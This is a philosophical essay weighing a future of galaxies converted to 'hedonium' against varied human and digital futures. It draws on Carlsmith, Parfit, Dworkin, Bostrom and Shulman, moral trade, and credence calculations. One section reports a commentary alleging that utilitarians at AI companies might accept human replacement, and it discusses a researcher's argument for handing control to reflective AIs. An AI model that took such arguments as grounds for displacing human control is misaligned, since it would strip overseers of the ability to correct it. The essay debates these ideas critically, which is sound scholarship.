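Unlike a paperclip maximizer, a hedonium maximizer would count its victims' pain and lost pleasure as bad, and so would prefer to kill them painlessly. But these harms are tiny compared with the pleasure that even one galaxy of hedonium could produce, so it would still kill them if nothing stopped it. A friendship maximizer would do the same, because eight billion humans are not the most efficient source of friendship. The charge therefore applies to any good that an agent maximizes without constraints.

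Carlsmith separates the fear that paperclip maximizers will kill people, steal and overthrow governments from the fear that they will control the future and use the galaxies for something worthless. To isolate the second, he imagines humans who love paperclips and obey every law. They work hard, trade honestly and gradually come to own most of the resources of the future, while everyone else keeps a secure and ample territory. He thinks that turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would still be a catastrophic waste, but very different from killing people and taking their property.

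Law-abiding hedonium enthusiasts are just as easy to imagine. They would kill nobody, so a critic could object only to what they made or to how much of the universe they used. Good behaviour would not guarantee a good future because, as Carlsmith points out, a society could respect property and pass its laws democratically while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared.

Hedonists can join the law-abiding group without giving up hedonism. Their theory describes what is good for someone, and the total view ranks outcomes, but neither requires anyone to bring about the top-ranked outcome by every available means. A hedonist can accept side constraints, such as a ban on killing, that hold even when breaking them would do more good. Hedonists who think they may be wrong about what the universe should contain have another reason for restraint.

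A strict utilitarian rejects side constraints and can offer only practical reasons for sparing people. Leaving them one galaxy gives up about one 20-billionth of the total. If trying to take that galaxy adds more than a one in 20 billion chance of losing everything else, perhaps because the inhabitants fight back, even a pure maximizer should leave them alone. This is a good reason for an agent with rivals, but not for one too powerful to resist, like the agent in the paperclip story.

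### Whether pleasure is an arbitrary target

A paperclip has no experiences, so nothing can go well or badly for it. If a bliss unit feels pleasure, that pleasure is good for it, and switching the unit off would end it. A hedonist can point to this difference without claiming that pleasure is the only good.

Carlsmith notes that the usual story of the paperclip maximizer works just as well if the machine is conscious. On a desire theory, a conscious maximizer would benefit from getting the paperclips it wants. But that benefit would go to a single mind, however many paperclips it made, whereas a trillion bliss units with feelings would be a trillion subjects.

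This answer fails if the units feel nothing. A universe of machines that run the computations associated with reward, but have no experience, would matter to nobody inside it, just like a universe of paperclips. The mistake would also be harder to notice, because a paperclip maximizer can count its paperclips, but nobody has an instrument that detects pleasure in an unfamiliar kind of mind.

Some desire theorists will object that bliss matters to a unit only if the unit wants it. A metaethical objection is that if nothing is valuable independently of someone's attitudes, then the preference for pleasure over paperclips is a fact about us. But the same would be true of our preference for friendship, knowledge and everything else on an objective list. Pleasure would still be a much less arbitrary target than paperclips from a human point of view, because nearly everyone wants it for themselves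 and the people they love.

The hedonist can therefore defend pleasure as one target, but it is harder to defend it as the only one, because people care about many other things too. A bliss unit has a point of view, but this shows at most that hedonium has some value that paperclips lack.

### The claim that utilitarians at AI companies endanger humanity

*Suicidal Compassion*, a commentary published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, turned the comparison into an accusation against real people, claiming that utilitarian views at AI companies endanger humanity. Its only listed author is Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on the EA Forum, recommends the commentary as well informed and tells effective altruists to be ready to answer it.

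Hendrycks starts from the utilitarian principle that no species' well-being counts for more than another's. If AIs could turn resources into pleasure much more efficiently than humans, total utilitarianism implies that the AIs should get the resources. He adds that many influential people at AI companies lean towards this theory. They may all hope that humans survive, and he concedes that perhaps none of those he names would endorse extinction. But nobody can control the outcome precisely, and he thinks some utilitarians would risk extinction to preserve the chance of bliss on a cosmic scale.

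The argument from total utilitarianism for giving AIs the resources uses the same arithmetic as the argument for hedonium. It is sound if one accepts the theory and accepts that the AIs would turn resources into welfare efficiently. The claims about what people believe and would do need a different kind of evidence.

The AI Frontiers commentary relies on estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5 per cent because they think AI will be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates for the whole profession, but the commentary uses them to support a claim about its leaders. Someone might also think AIs will be morally superior because they will be wiser or kinder, without wanting to maximize pleasure.

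The evidence about leaders is mostly biographical. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who founded two central effective altruist organizations and now works at Anthropic. The commentary also lists a marriage and a former marriage between Anthropic staff and founders of the movement. People with such ties have met the movement's ideas but may not accept them. MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, told Mounk in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism* that people confuse the movement with more controversial ideas such as utilitarianism. He has an interest in making that distinction, but he and Moorhouse also take seriously the possibility that a future of happiness machines would have lost almost everything of value.

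Hendrycks also cites two philosophers outside the companies, Shulman and Bostrom, who discuss a compromise in which AIs that gain enormously from resources receive 99.99 per cent of them and humans receive 0.01 per cent. Hendrycks calls the human share a terrarium and infers that utilitarians forced to choose between the two groups would almost certainly choose the AIs. However, if the split applied to 20 billion reachable galaxies, humans would keep 2 million. The compromise is stronger evidence of how its supporters would share abundant resources than of what they would do if they had to choose.

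Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, though, as the commentary acknowledges, he was comparing AI control with rule by a single human. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian who has worked at Forethought, goes further and argues for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. His argument is the most direct support for the worry in the commentary. But an AI that reflected carefully might reject hedonium, and Hendrycks does not identify anyone at an AI company who made a decision in order to replace humans with happier machines.

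### Replies from the people it criticizes

Amodei has rejected the idea of handing government to AI, though he was responding to a different article. In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a dispute over whether humans should willingly step aside for AI. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reposted Axios report, quotes Amodei's reply that we should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He distinguished AI government from automating particular tasks, such as driving, which he often favours. People familiar with discussions at Anthropic told Axios that many there expect AI to take over decisions humans now make. That expectation could be dangerous for reasons unrelated to hedonium.

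Amanda Askell, who leads the team that shapes the character of Anthropic's AI model Claude, describes aims that do not sound like total utilitarianism. In W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* she says that models should be very responsive to human oversight for now, and that she wants advice from the major religious groups and political perspectives. Carlsmith, who has argued publicly against treating the universe as a utilitarian paperclip maximizer would, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining the company to help design Claude's character. Interviews and a single appointment cannot establish what most staff believe, but they are more relevant than staff members' past living arrangements.

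Utilitarians also have their own reasons to oppose a reckless transfer of power to AIs. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would probably not maximize anyone's well-being. AIs might also feel nothing, or might suffer. A utilitarian who takes these possibilities seriously can want humans to stay in control for a long time. This weakens the inference from utilitarian beliefs to support for replacing humans, although a utilitarian who became confident that the AIs were happy would have much less reason to delay.

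Adelstein's reply concerns the theory that Hendrycks recommends instead, his own Eigenism. It weights each being's well-being w by its connectedness c to the agent, giving a total of

c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ.

Bliss units in distant galaxies would have very low weights. Identical copies also share a fixed amount of concern, so a million would count for about as much as one. Adelstein objects in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, written before the commentary appeared, that the rule works the same way for pain, so if Bob is being tortured, torturing a million copies of him as well would make things little or no worse. He also calculates from Hendrycks's illustrative figures that, under the theory, each of us should count ourselves about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger.

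These objections show that a theory can avoid hedonium and still have conclusions as hard to accept as utilitarianism's, though they do not show that utilitarians are safe. An unwelcome conclusion is also not enough to refute impartiality, since slave owners would have found its conclusions unwelcome too.

### Hedonium without utilitarians

Keeping utilitarians out of AI companies might not prevent hedonium. Some people expect hedonium, or anything like it, to come mainly from minds that want happiness for themselves and those they care about. With advanced technology, such minds could redesign their own experiences as thoroughly as a utilitarian would redesign a galaxy. If each converted only its own resources, none would need to take anyone else's.

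Wanting to be happy is different from wanting as much happiness as possible to exist. Suppose a selfish AI controls enough computing power to run 10⁵⁰ blissful copies of itself. It has little reason to run them if it cares only about the original. If it wants to run them because each would be happy, it is already close to utilitarianism. As a rough comparison, today's billionaires probably do less good by spending on themselves than through their most thoughtful giving.

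A selfish mind may also stop well before it becomes a bliss unit, because the most efficient bliss might require it to delete its memories, language and attachments to other people. Someone who wants to be happy may refuse, out of the fear of losing themselves that Pearce describes. If ten billion owners each kept a recognizable self, they would produce ten billion different kinds of happy mind. These minds would use more resources per unit of pleasure than hedonium and look much more like the varied future.

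## Existing people's preferences about the cosmos as a cost

Many people alive now might not want anyone to make hedonium, even if the maker used only resources they owned. What these people would lose depends on the plan. They could lose their lives, or the prospect of longer and better ones. They could keep all of that and still have their wishes about places they will never see frustrated. They could also lose something they have a right to, such as a fair share of the galaxies, even if they would never have used it.

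The uniform future imposes all three costs, while the reserve future can impose some without the others. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, about a dozen for each of the 8 billion people alive today, so people who keep it need not become poorer or die sooner because other galaxies turn into hedonium. A hedonist would count any distress the news caused them, but could reduce it by keeping the news from them. Whether they lose anything else depends on how we treat their wishes and rights.

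### Wishes about places nobody alive will see

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He sympathizes and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears of it. A desire theory that counts all of a person's desires implies that this recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. He finds this implausible and rejects the theory.

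Philosophers call such desires remote. Other examples are wanting the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, or wanting people to flourish centuries from now. A wish about the Andromeda galaxy is remote in both distance and time. Light takes about 2.5 million years to get there, so everyone who has the wish now will probably be dead before anyone could build hedonium there. But Parfit also argued that desire theorists should accept that events after a person's death can be good or bad for them, so death alone does not rule out harm to these people.

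One way to exclude the stranger is to count only desires about one's own life. Parfit called this the Success Theory, and illustrated it with an exile who will never learn what became of his children. If their lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, he has failed at something he tried to do, which the theory counts as bad for him. Similarly, someone who had worked for decades towards a future of diverse civilizations might be worse off if the galaxies became hedonium, but someone who merely disliked the idea would not be.

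It is hard to say exactly which desires are about one's own life, because anyone can rephrase a remote wish as a wish to live in a universe that will never fill up with hedonium. A defender of the unrestricted theory can also point out that a parent's wish for a daughter's safe arrival seems to matter even if the parent never learns that she arrived. If that wish counts and the wish for the stranger's recovery doesn't, the difference must lie in the parent's relationship with the daughter, and few people have a comparable relationship with a distant galaxy.

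### Preferences about what others get

Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), which BLTC Research's *Preference* summarizes, that a wish can affect someone's well-being and still have no place in a public decision. He distinguished personal preferences, which are about what we ourselves do or get, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. Dworkin thought that treating people as equals when assigning goods and opportunities means counting only their personal preferences, because counting external ones too would count some people twice.

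Suppose Ann and Bob want the same flat equally, and three neighbours want Ann to have it. If we add up all these preferences, Ann's popularity makes her interest count four times and she wins by four to one, though she would benefit no more than Bob.

The economist John Harsanyi, who defended a utilitarianism based on preferences, at first excluded fewer preferences. In his chapter of Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he left out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, so it creates no obligation to help one person hurt another. He later excluded external preferences in general, for a reason like Dworkin's.

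The narrower rule removes little of the opposition to hedonium. Someone who wants the galaxies to contain friendship and discovery need not bear bliss units any ill will. Dworkin's rule removes nearly all of it, since a wish that bliss units should not have the galaxies is about what others get. But it also removes the hedonist's wish that they should. (A wish to leave a galaxy empty as wilderness is harder to classify, because nobody gets anything.)

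Harsanyi also wanted to correct preferences for mistakes. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he defines an informed preference as one a person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. For example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that would not work, but his informed preference is for the one that would. Similarly, someone who opposes hedonium because they imagine the units being bored might stop objecting, and someone who supports it because they imagine happy families might stop supporting it. Harsanyi thought informed people would still care about more than their own experiences, because people want real success and real love, not just the belief that they have them.

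The next table uses invented numbers to show how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose 6 billion people want distant galaxies to hold something other than bliss units, 1 billion want hedonium there, and 1 billion have no opinion. Every wish has a strength of 1. Of the opponents, 1 billion would stop objecting if they knew more, and another 500 million object only out of envy. For 100 million opponents and 10 million supporters, the far future is their life's work.

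| Wishes that count | Opposed (millions) | In favour (millions) | Net cost of hedonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wishes | 6,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| All except antisocial ones | 5,500 | 1,000 | 4,500 |
| Informed wishes | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Wishes about one's own life | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Personal preferences only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether we count people's wishes about distant places affects the total much more than whether we correct those wishes for ignorance and envy. A drawback of Dworkin's rule is that it discards generous wishes along with hostile ones. It would be odd to plan the far future without giving any weight to what people want for their descendants.

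### Keeping the Milky Way

Bostrom proposed the compromise behind the reserve future while discussing an AI instructed to do whatever is morally right. If hedonistic utilitarianism were true, such an AI might replace us all with hedonium. He suggested setting aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and animals could thrive for billions of years and perhaps develop into something better. He was inclined to prefer this option and thought doing so was "consistent with placing great weight on morality".

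A hedonist would lose very little by giving up one galaxy. If 20 billion galaxies are reachable, as Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate, and each could yield the same amount of pleasure, the loss would be 0.000000005 per cent of the total.

Haggstrom thinks this fraction is the wrong thing to look at because the choice between the two plans affects only the Milky Way. The other galaxies become hedonium either way. The choice might be between 10²⁴ beings who thrive there and 10⁴⁵ who are even happier. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, choosing the smaller number would be far worse than every wrong people have ever committed on Earth. Defending that choice by pointing to the hedonium elsewhere might be no better than excusing a murder because more than 7 billion people are still alive. Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but doubts that someone who acts on it is giving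 morality great weight.

Haggstrom is right on the total view, because a galaxy of pleasure adds the same value whether it is the only one or the last of 20 billion. The fraction would matter if each further galaxy of hedonium added less value than the one before, as it does on views that cap how good a future can be. It also matters in a negotiation, because a hedonist who can get all but one 20-billionth of what they want has little reason to risk a fight over the rest.

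The 99.99 to 0.01 per cent split that Hendrycks criticizes would leave humans a much larger share, 2 million galaxies. It comes from *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), in which Shulman and Bostrom discuss "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more well-being from resources than humans do. For a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, they think it may be at least 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth. A hedonist would lose 2 million times as much value under the split as if humans kept only the Milky Way.

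Super-beneficiaries need not be bliss units. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds could have deeper friendships, greater achievements and better moral characters than any human. Someone who objects to hedonium might be happy for minds like these to have 99.99 per cent of the galaxies.

If the rest of the cosmos does become hedonium, both compromises largely satisfy people's wishes for their own lives. One galaxy is more than enough for long, rich lives, and for anyone who only wants friendship and discovery to survive somewhere in the cosmos. But someone who wants varied lives to fill most of the cosmos gets one 20-billionth of it under Bostrom's proposal and one 10,000th under the split. Someone who wants no bliss units anywhere gets nothing from either, because a larger home for them doesn't change what the other galaxies contain.

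Shulman and Bostrom think making the compromise last is harder than describing a good one. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the agreement. Bliss units cannot do this because they neither understand agreements nor want to keep them, so something else would have to guard the border of the Milky Way for billions of years.

### Adding wishes to pleasures

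Suppose we ignore Dworkin's advice, count every existing person's wish about the cosmos and add it to everyone's pleasure. For illustration, let each galaxy have 100 billion stars, and let designers get only 1 unit of pleasure from each star. The 20 billion galaxies then yield 2 × 10²¹ units. If all 8 billion people object, each person's frustrated wish would have to be as bad as losing

2 × 10²¹ / (8 × 10⁹) = 250 billion

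units of pleasure. In the example of the composer and the oyster, Haydn's whole life had 770. Nobody's wish about distant galaxies is worth more than 300 million lives like Haydn's, so the hedonium wins easily, although the example assumes an absurdly low yield.

Critics of utilitarianism have long objected to sums of this kind. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses Bernard Williams's example of a prejudiced majority that finds the mere presence of a small minority very disagreeable. Adding up everyone's satisfaction could favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare replied that such cases are unrealistic because no real prejudice is intense enough. Chang answers that, however strong or weak the feelings on each side, the sum would favour persecution at some ratio of persecutors to victims.

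Hare's reply is even weaker for hedonium, since the plan aims to create an overwhelming number of beneficiaries. Ignoring external preferences would not help existing people either. Ignoring them protects Williams's minority because the majority's satisfaction comes from prejudice, but a bliss unit enjoys its own state and has no opinion about anyone else, so its pleasure would still count.

A preference utilitarian might avoid this result by adding up preferences instead of pleasures. Units without desires would then add nothing, so existing people's wishes would decide the matter. But a designer could give each unit a desire for its own bliss, and we would need to compare the strength of that desire with the strength of a person's wish. Shulman and Bostrom explain that standard utility theory measures the strength of a preference only against the same agent's other preferences. Methods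 that give every agent an equal say stop one mind from dominating by wanting things intensely, but 2 × 10²¹ minds could still dominate by number. These methods might also give a digital thermostat as much say as a person.

Another response is to deny that the units' pleasure gives us a reason to create them. Jan Narveson's slogan is that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. On a strict version of this view, we have no duty to create bliss units, and we have a duty not to if creating them would harm existing people. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the strict view also gives us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, so most people would reject it. A weaker view could give existing people extra weight, but a fixed multiplier helps little. Even if we multiplied their losses by a million, each frustrated wish would still have to be as bad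 as losing 250,000 units of pleasure to offset the bliss units' pleasure.

### Rights and boundaries

Rights-based views do not treat some claims as costs to be weighed against benefits. Shulman and Bostrom note that on many such views, giving your own possessions to whoever would benefit most is admirable but not required, and giving away other people's possessions in the same way is wrong. Killing someone to make room for bliss units is also wrong on these views, however many units there would be.

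Some philosophers also compare claims one at a time instead of adding them up. On this view, a person's claim to stay alive is stronger than any single bliss unit's claim to a moment of pleasure, even if there are trillions of units. But one giant mind capable of more happiness than all of humanity might have a stronger claim than any person. The EA Forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate these two cases. Their definition of a super-beneficiary is an individual who gains more from resources than a human would, but some of their argument depends on digital minds outnumbering us. The difference matters here because hedonium outweighs us mainly through the number of bliss units.

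Bargaining views also avoid the sum, by weighting people according to what they could get without an agreement. Bliss units that do not exist yet have nothing to bargain with, and even existing ones could not refuse an offer. Such views protect people with power, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that they come close to "might makes right". They would also let us ignore babies, animals and any digital mind too weak to resist.

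It is much less clear whether anyone has a right to a distant galaxy. Carlsmith says distant galaxies are not "ours" in any meaningful sense. He compares competition over them to two countries racing to settle uninhabited land, which is very different from one country invading the other. Such conflicts can matter enormously, but he thinks they do not justify the kind of violence that self-defence does.

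He also describes "meddling preferences", which are preferences about what other people do in a space that is properly theirs. A hedonist who wants to replace your stamp collection with something more pleasant is meddling. But if hedonists had acquired a galaxy fairly, your wish that they not fill it with bliss units would be meddling too. Liberal societies usually give such wishes little weight unless someone is being hurt, and nobody is hurt in a galaxy of bliss. While nobody owns the galaxy, though, your wish to see it used differently is a competing claim rather than meddling.

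The reserve future may therefore wrong people even if it leaves them comfortable. If the 20 billion galaxies were divided equally among 8 billion people, each person would get 2.5. A hedonist who reserved the Milky Way for everyone and took the rest without asking would deprive each person of nearly all their share. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that any way of allocating space would be catastrophic according to some moral views. Giving galaxies to whoever arrives first could leave very few people owning them, and dividing them equally could give many to people who have no use for them.

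Carlsmith's idea of niceness applies even where nobody has a right. Being nice, in his sense, means treating others' wants as reasons in themselves, though not decisive ones, and helping others on their own terms when that requires giving up little. This holds whether or not remote wishes affect well-being, so Parfit has some reason to respect the stranger's wishes as well as promote their health. A nice hedonist would leave people the Milky Way because it is such a small share of the cosmos, and would probably give up much more for people who cared about other galaxies. A nice opponent would not insist that every galaxy be free of hedonium. But niceness does not determine how many galaxies each side should get.

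### Trading galaxies

People who disagree about value could settle the question themselves by agreement. The philosopher Toby Ord, who introduced the term "moral trade", defines it in *Moral Trade* as an exchange that leaves both sides thinking the world is a better place or that they have better met their moral obligations. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a trade much like the reserve future. A majority with common-sense values turns the Milky Way into its utopia, a smaller group of total utilitarians takes all the other accessible galaxies, and both get nearly everything they want. The galaxies could end up exactly as in Bostrom's proposal, but everyone would have agreed to it.

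*Gains from Trade through Compromise* uses a simple example to show why people might agree. Two sides with opposed goals are equally likely to win a fight. Each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for both. Suppose the two sides are a hedonist and someone who mainly wants a good life for humanity, and the second person values the reserve future at 90. The hedonist values it at 99.999999995, so both should prefer it to fighting.

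The trade fails if the second person wants as many galaxies of varied lives as possible, because the reserve future is then worth only 0.000000005 to them. An even split is worth 50 to each side, which is no more than a fight is worth, though it avoids the destruction and the risk. Forethought expects little mutual gain between views that value resources in proportion to their amount, because each side wants the same galaxies for its own very specific purpose.

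They might still agree on a mixed good. Forethought suggests that people who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom could create a society that is both very blissful and very wise. Both groups would prefer this to splitting the resources evenly if it gave each more than half of what they could achieve with all the resources. Such a compromise is hard with hedonium, which is efficient because it leaves out the faculties that wisdom requires. With the illustrative yields, the varied future gives the hedonist only 1 per cent of the possible pleasure, so the hedonist would refuse to have it in every galaxy.

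The timing of the bargain matters too. Forethought notes that people whose needs are easily met may get most of what they want from an early agreement, but that once they are very rich, their remaining wishes may grow with the resources available. People today might gladly give up all the other galaxies in exchange for a secure Milky Way, and their descendants might think they gave up far too much. The outcome of trade also depends on who has power. A few rulers could divide the cosmos without consulting anyone, a majority could ban hedonium even in galaxies it had no other use for, and some groups could threaten to create suffering unless others gave up their share.

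### What the public wants

All these ways of counting require some knowledge of what people want from the far future. AI Frontiers claims that the vast majority of the public rejects the utilitarian outlook it attributes to AI developers, but cites no poll. Inglis's experiment on the pure pleasure machine is more relevant, but everyone in her story gives up an existing life, so her participants' overwhelming rejection may reflect that loss as much as any preference about the cosmos.

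A survey could separate the two by telling people that they and their descendants will keep the Milky Way, then asking whether they mind hedonium in galaxies no human will ever visit. It could also ask what they would give up to prevent it. Someone who objects but would not sacrifice a day's pay probably has a weak wish, unless they doubt the sacrifice would make any difference. The answers would help a desire theorist or a negotiator but make almost no difference to a hedonist, who would count only how the respondents felt.

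## How likely it is that every premise behind hedonium holds

Even if nobody objected to hedonium and the galaxies were free to use, filling them with bliss units could be a mistake, because that uniform future is near-best only if several claims about value and minds are all true. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future near-best if it has at least 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible one.

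### The five premises

1. Hedonism is correct.
2. Pleasure needs no object and no separate desire.
3. Copies add up in full, so a trillion identical bliss units are worth a trillion times as much as one.
4. The theory of consciousness that the designer relies on is right.
5. The units built from that theory feel pleasure, and not something neutral or painful.

Premises 4 and 5 are separate because we could have a correct theory of which systems are conscious and still not know which of them are enjoying themselves.

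Even premise 5 may be too weak a requirement on the designer. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, on views that value each parcel of resources separately, even a future with half the best feasible value would have to put almost all resources to some very specific use. They mention a survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If possible kinds of bliss differ that much in pleasure per unit of resources, a designer who settled for the second-best kind would produce at most half the possible pleasure, well short of a near-best future.

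### Multiplying credences

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The chain rule of probability gives the credence that all five premises are true:

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4).

The vertical bar means "given", so P(2 | 1) is the credence that pleasure needs no object or separate desire if hedonism is correct.

Someone might, for illustration, assign a credence of 0.2 to hedonism, and then 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 to the next three premises, each given the ones before it. Their credence that all four hold would then be 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.0216. Adding premise 5 with a credence of 0.9, given the other four, lowers this only to 0.019.

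The credence in each premise should be conditional on the premises before it. Someone might have a credence of only 0.4 that pleasure needs no object or desire, but their credence given hedonism could well be 0.6, because a hedonist who argues, like Rawlette, from the felt goodness of pleasure already thinks of pleasure as a feeling. Using 0.4 instead of 0.6 would make the result a third too low.

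A long list of premises can also make a conclusion seem too unlikely. Splitting a premise into smaller claims should not make it less likely, but if we split premise 4 into ten claims, gave each a credence of 0.7 and multiplied, we would get less than 0.03 for the whole premise. If the claims tend to be true together, our credence in the later ones should rise towards 1 as we assume the earlier ones.

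The figure of 0.02 also leaves out other routes to the same conclusion. An objective-list theorist who simply adds up goods can rank the uniform future first without accepting hedonism. If we give such theories a credence of 0.05 and keep the other illustrative numbers, the total rises from 0.0216 to 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.027.

### When the premises depend on each other

Two premises are independent if learning that one is true would not change our credence in the other. With credences of 0.2 in hedonism and 0.3 in the theory of consciousness, independence gives a joint credence of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Without independence, all we know is that

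max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b),

where a and b are the separate credences. Here the joint credence can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. It is 0 if hedonism and the theory can't both be true, and 0.2 if the theory is certain to be true given hedonism.

There are reasons to expect some dependence between these premises. Someone who accepts hedonism because introspection seems to reveal the goodness of pleasure should become less confident in it if the right theory of consciousness implies that introspection misleads us. They should become more confident if the right theory treats pleasantness as a simple felt quality. Suppose the credence in the designer's theory is 0.5 given hedonism and 0.25 otherwise. The overall credence in the theory is still 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3, but the joint credence in hedonism and the theory rises from 0.06 to 0.1.

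Credence that every premise holds cannot exceed credence in the least likely premise, no matter how the premises depend on each other. Someone who is 20 per cent confident in hedonism can be at most 20 per cent confident that all the premises hold.

### What a low credence leaves open

Even at a joint credence of 0.02, the proposal could still be worth pursuing if the outcome would be good enough. A 2 per cent chance of saving a thousand people can be worth more than saving one person for certain. However, theories of value differ on how good the outcome would be.

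Even a convinced hedonist has to account for uncertainty about the other premises. Given hedonism, premises 2 to 4 have a joint credence of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.108. If premise 5 were certain, the hedonist would expect at least 10.8 units of pleasure from the uniform future's illustrative 100 and no more than 1 from the varied future, and so would still strongly favor the uniform future.

The possibility of pain lowers the plan's expected value. If a failed unit could suffer as intensely as a successful one enjoys itself, building the units is better than building nothing only if pleasure is more likely than pain. If the pain could be four times as intense, as in the earlier dolorium example, pleasure would have to be more than four times as likely as pain.

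The relevant comparison for 0.02 is with the chances of the alternatives, not with certainty. If only a very specific use of resources is near-best, almost any detailed plan, including one for the varied future, has a low chance of being near-best.

### What philosophers believe

Readers without firm views may want to know what professional philosophers think. In late 2020, 1,785 philosophers, 23 per cent of those invited, completed the survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023). The table shows their answers to two of the questions, taken from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The "accept or lean toward" figures include people who endorsed more than one answer.

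| Question | Answer | Accept or lean toward | Chose only this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being (967 respondents) | Hedonism/experientialism | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| | Desire satisfaction | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| | Objective list | 53.2% | 49.9% |
| | Other, including several answers | – | 24.8% |
| Consciousness (1,020 respondents) | Dualism | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| | Eliminativism | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| | Functionalism | 33.0% | 29.5% |
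| | Identity theory | 13.3% | 11.5% |
| | Panpsychism | 7.5% | 6.1% |
| | Other, including several answers | – | 29.1% |

Objective-list theories are more than four times as popular as hedonism, and no theory of consciousness has a majority. The survey also asked which groups have some conscious members. Of 1,092 respondents, 39.2 per cent accepted or leaned toward including future AI systems, and 26.8 per cent rejected or leaned against it. These answers predate the AI systems now in use, so opinion may have changed. The 2009 survey didn't ask about well-being or theories of consciousness, so there are no earlier answers on those questions to compare with.

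Bourget and Chalmers also published correlations between philosophers' answers. Those who favour objective-list theories tend to think that the meaning of life is objective (a correlation of 0.46). None of the correlations above 0.43 on their main list connects a theory of well-being with a theory of consciousness. This gives mild support to treating the two as roughly independent, but opinions need not correlate in the same way that the claims depend on each other.

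### Why a share of philosophers is not a probability

Bourget and Chalmers decline to treat their survey as a guide to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it. That is a reason not to read the 12.7 per cent as a credence of 0.127 in hedonism.

A survey of this kind also records people's favourite answers but not their credence in the others. If ten philosophers each had a credence of 0.5 in objective-list theories, 0.3 in hedonism and 0.2 in desire theories, and each named the theory they found most likely, hedonism would get 0 per cent, although their average credence in it would be 0.3.

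The result also depends on whom we ask. In the same survey, 78 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion endorsed theism, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. The specialists may know the arguments better, or believers may be more likely to enter the field. The order of the questions can also matter. The share who would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five was about 78 or 89 per cent, depending on whether the question came before or after a similar one about pushing a man off a bridge.

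Finally, the survey's options do not match the premises. "Hedonism/experientialism" also covers people who think only experience matters but some valuable experiences aren't pleasures. A functionalist, who thinks a mind consists in what its parts do, may still reject a particular designer's account of which functions produce bliss. The survey is a good reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain about these theories, but its percentages can't be used as the probabilities in the chain rule.

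### Risks that other digital futures share

Like hedonium, a digital version of the varied future depends on a theory of consciousness. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* describes one in which simulated people meet each other, gain skills, create art and pursue goals in a virtual space. The post suggests that most people would already reject this future. Anyone who accepts it shares part of the hedonium designer's risk, because if the simulated people feel nothing, their future contains no more pleasure than a universe of failed hedonium.

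When hedonium is compared with this future, only its extra risk should count against it. Simulated people could have all the functions of a human brain, while bliss units would lack memory, language and much else, so a theory could be right about simulated people and wrong about bliss units. Suppose our credence that simulated people would be conscious is 0.5, and our credence in the theory behind the bliss units, assuming simulated people would be conscious, is 0.6. If that theory also implies that simulated people are conscious, its overall credence is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, as before.

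| Future | Illustrative credence in what it assumes about consciousness |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.3 |
| Varied, with digital minds | 0.5 |
| Varied, with biological minds | Close to 1 |

The factor of 0.5 applies to both digital futures. Without it, the first four premises give 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.043, twice the earlier figure of 0.0216. Someone who uses 0.0216 against hedonium but assumes that simulated people would be conscious counts a shared risk against only one of the two futures.

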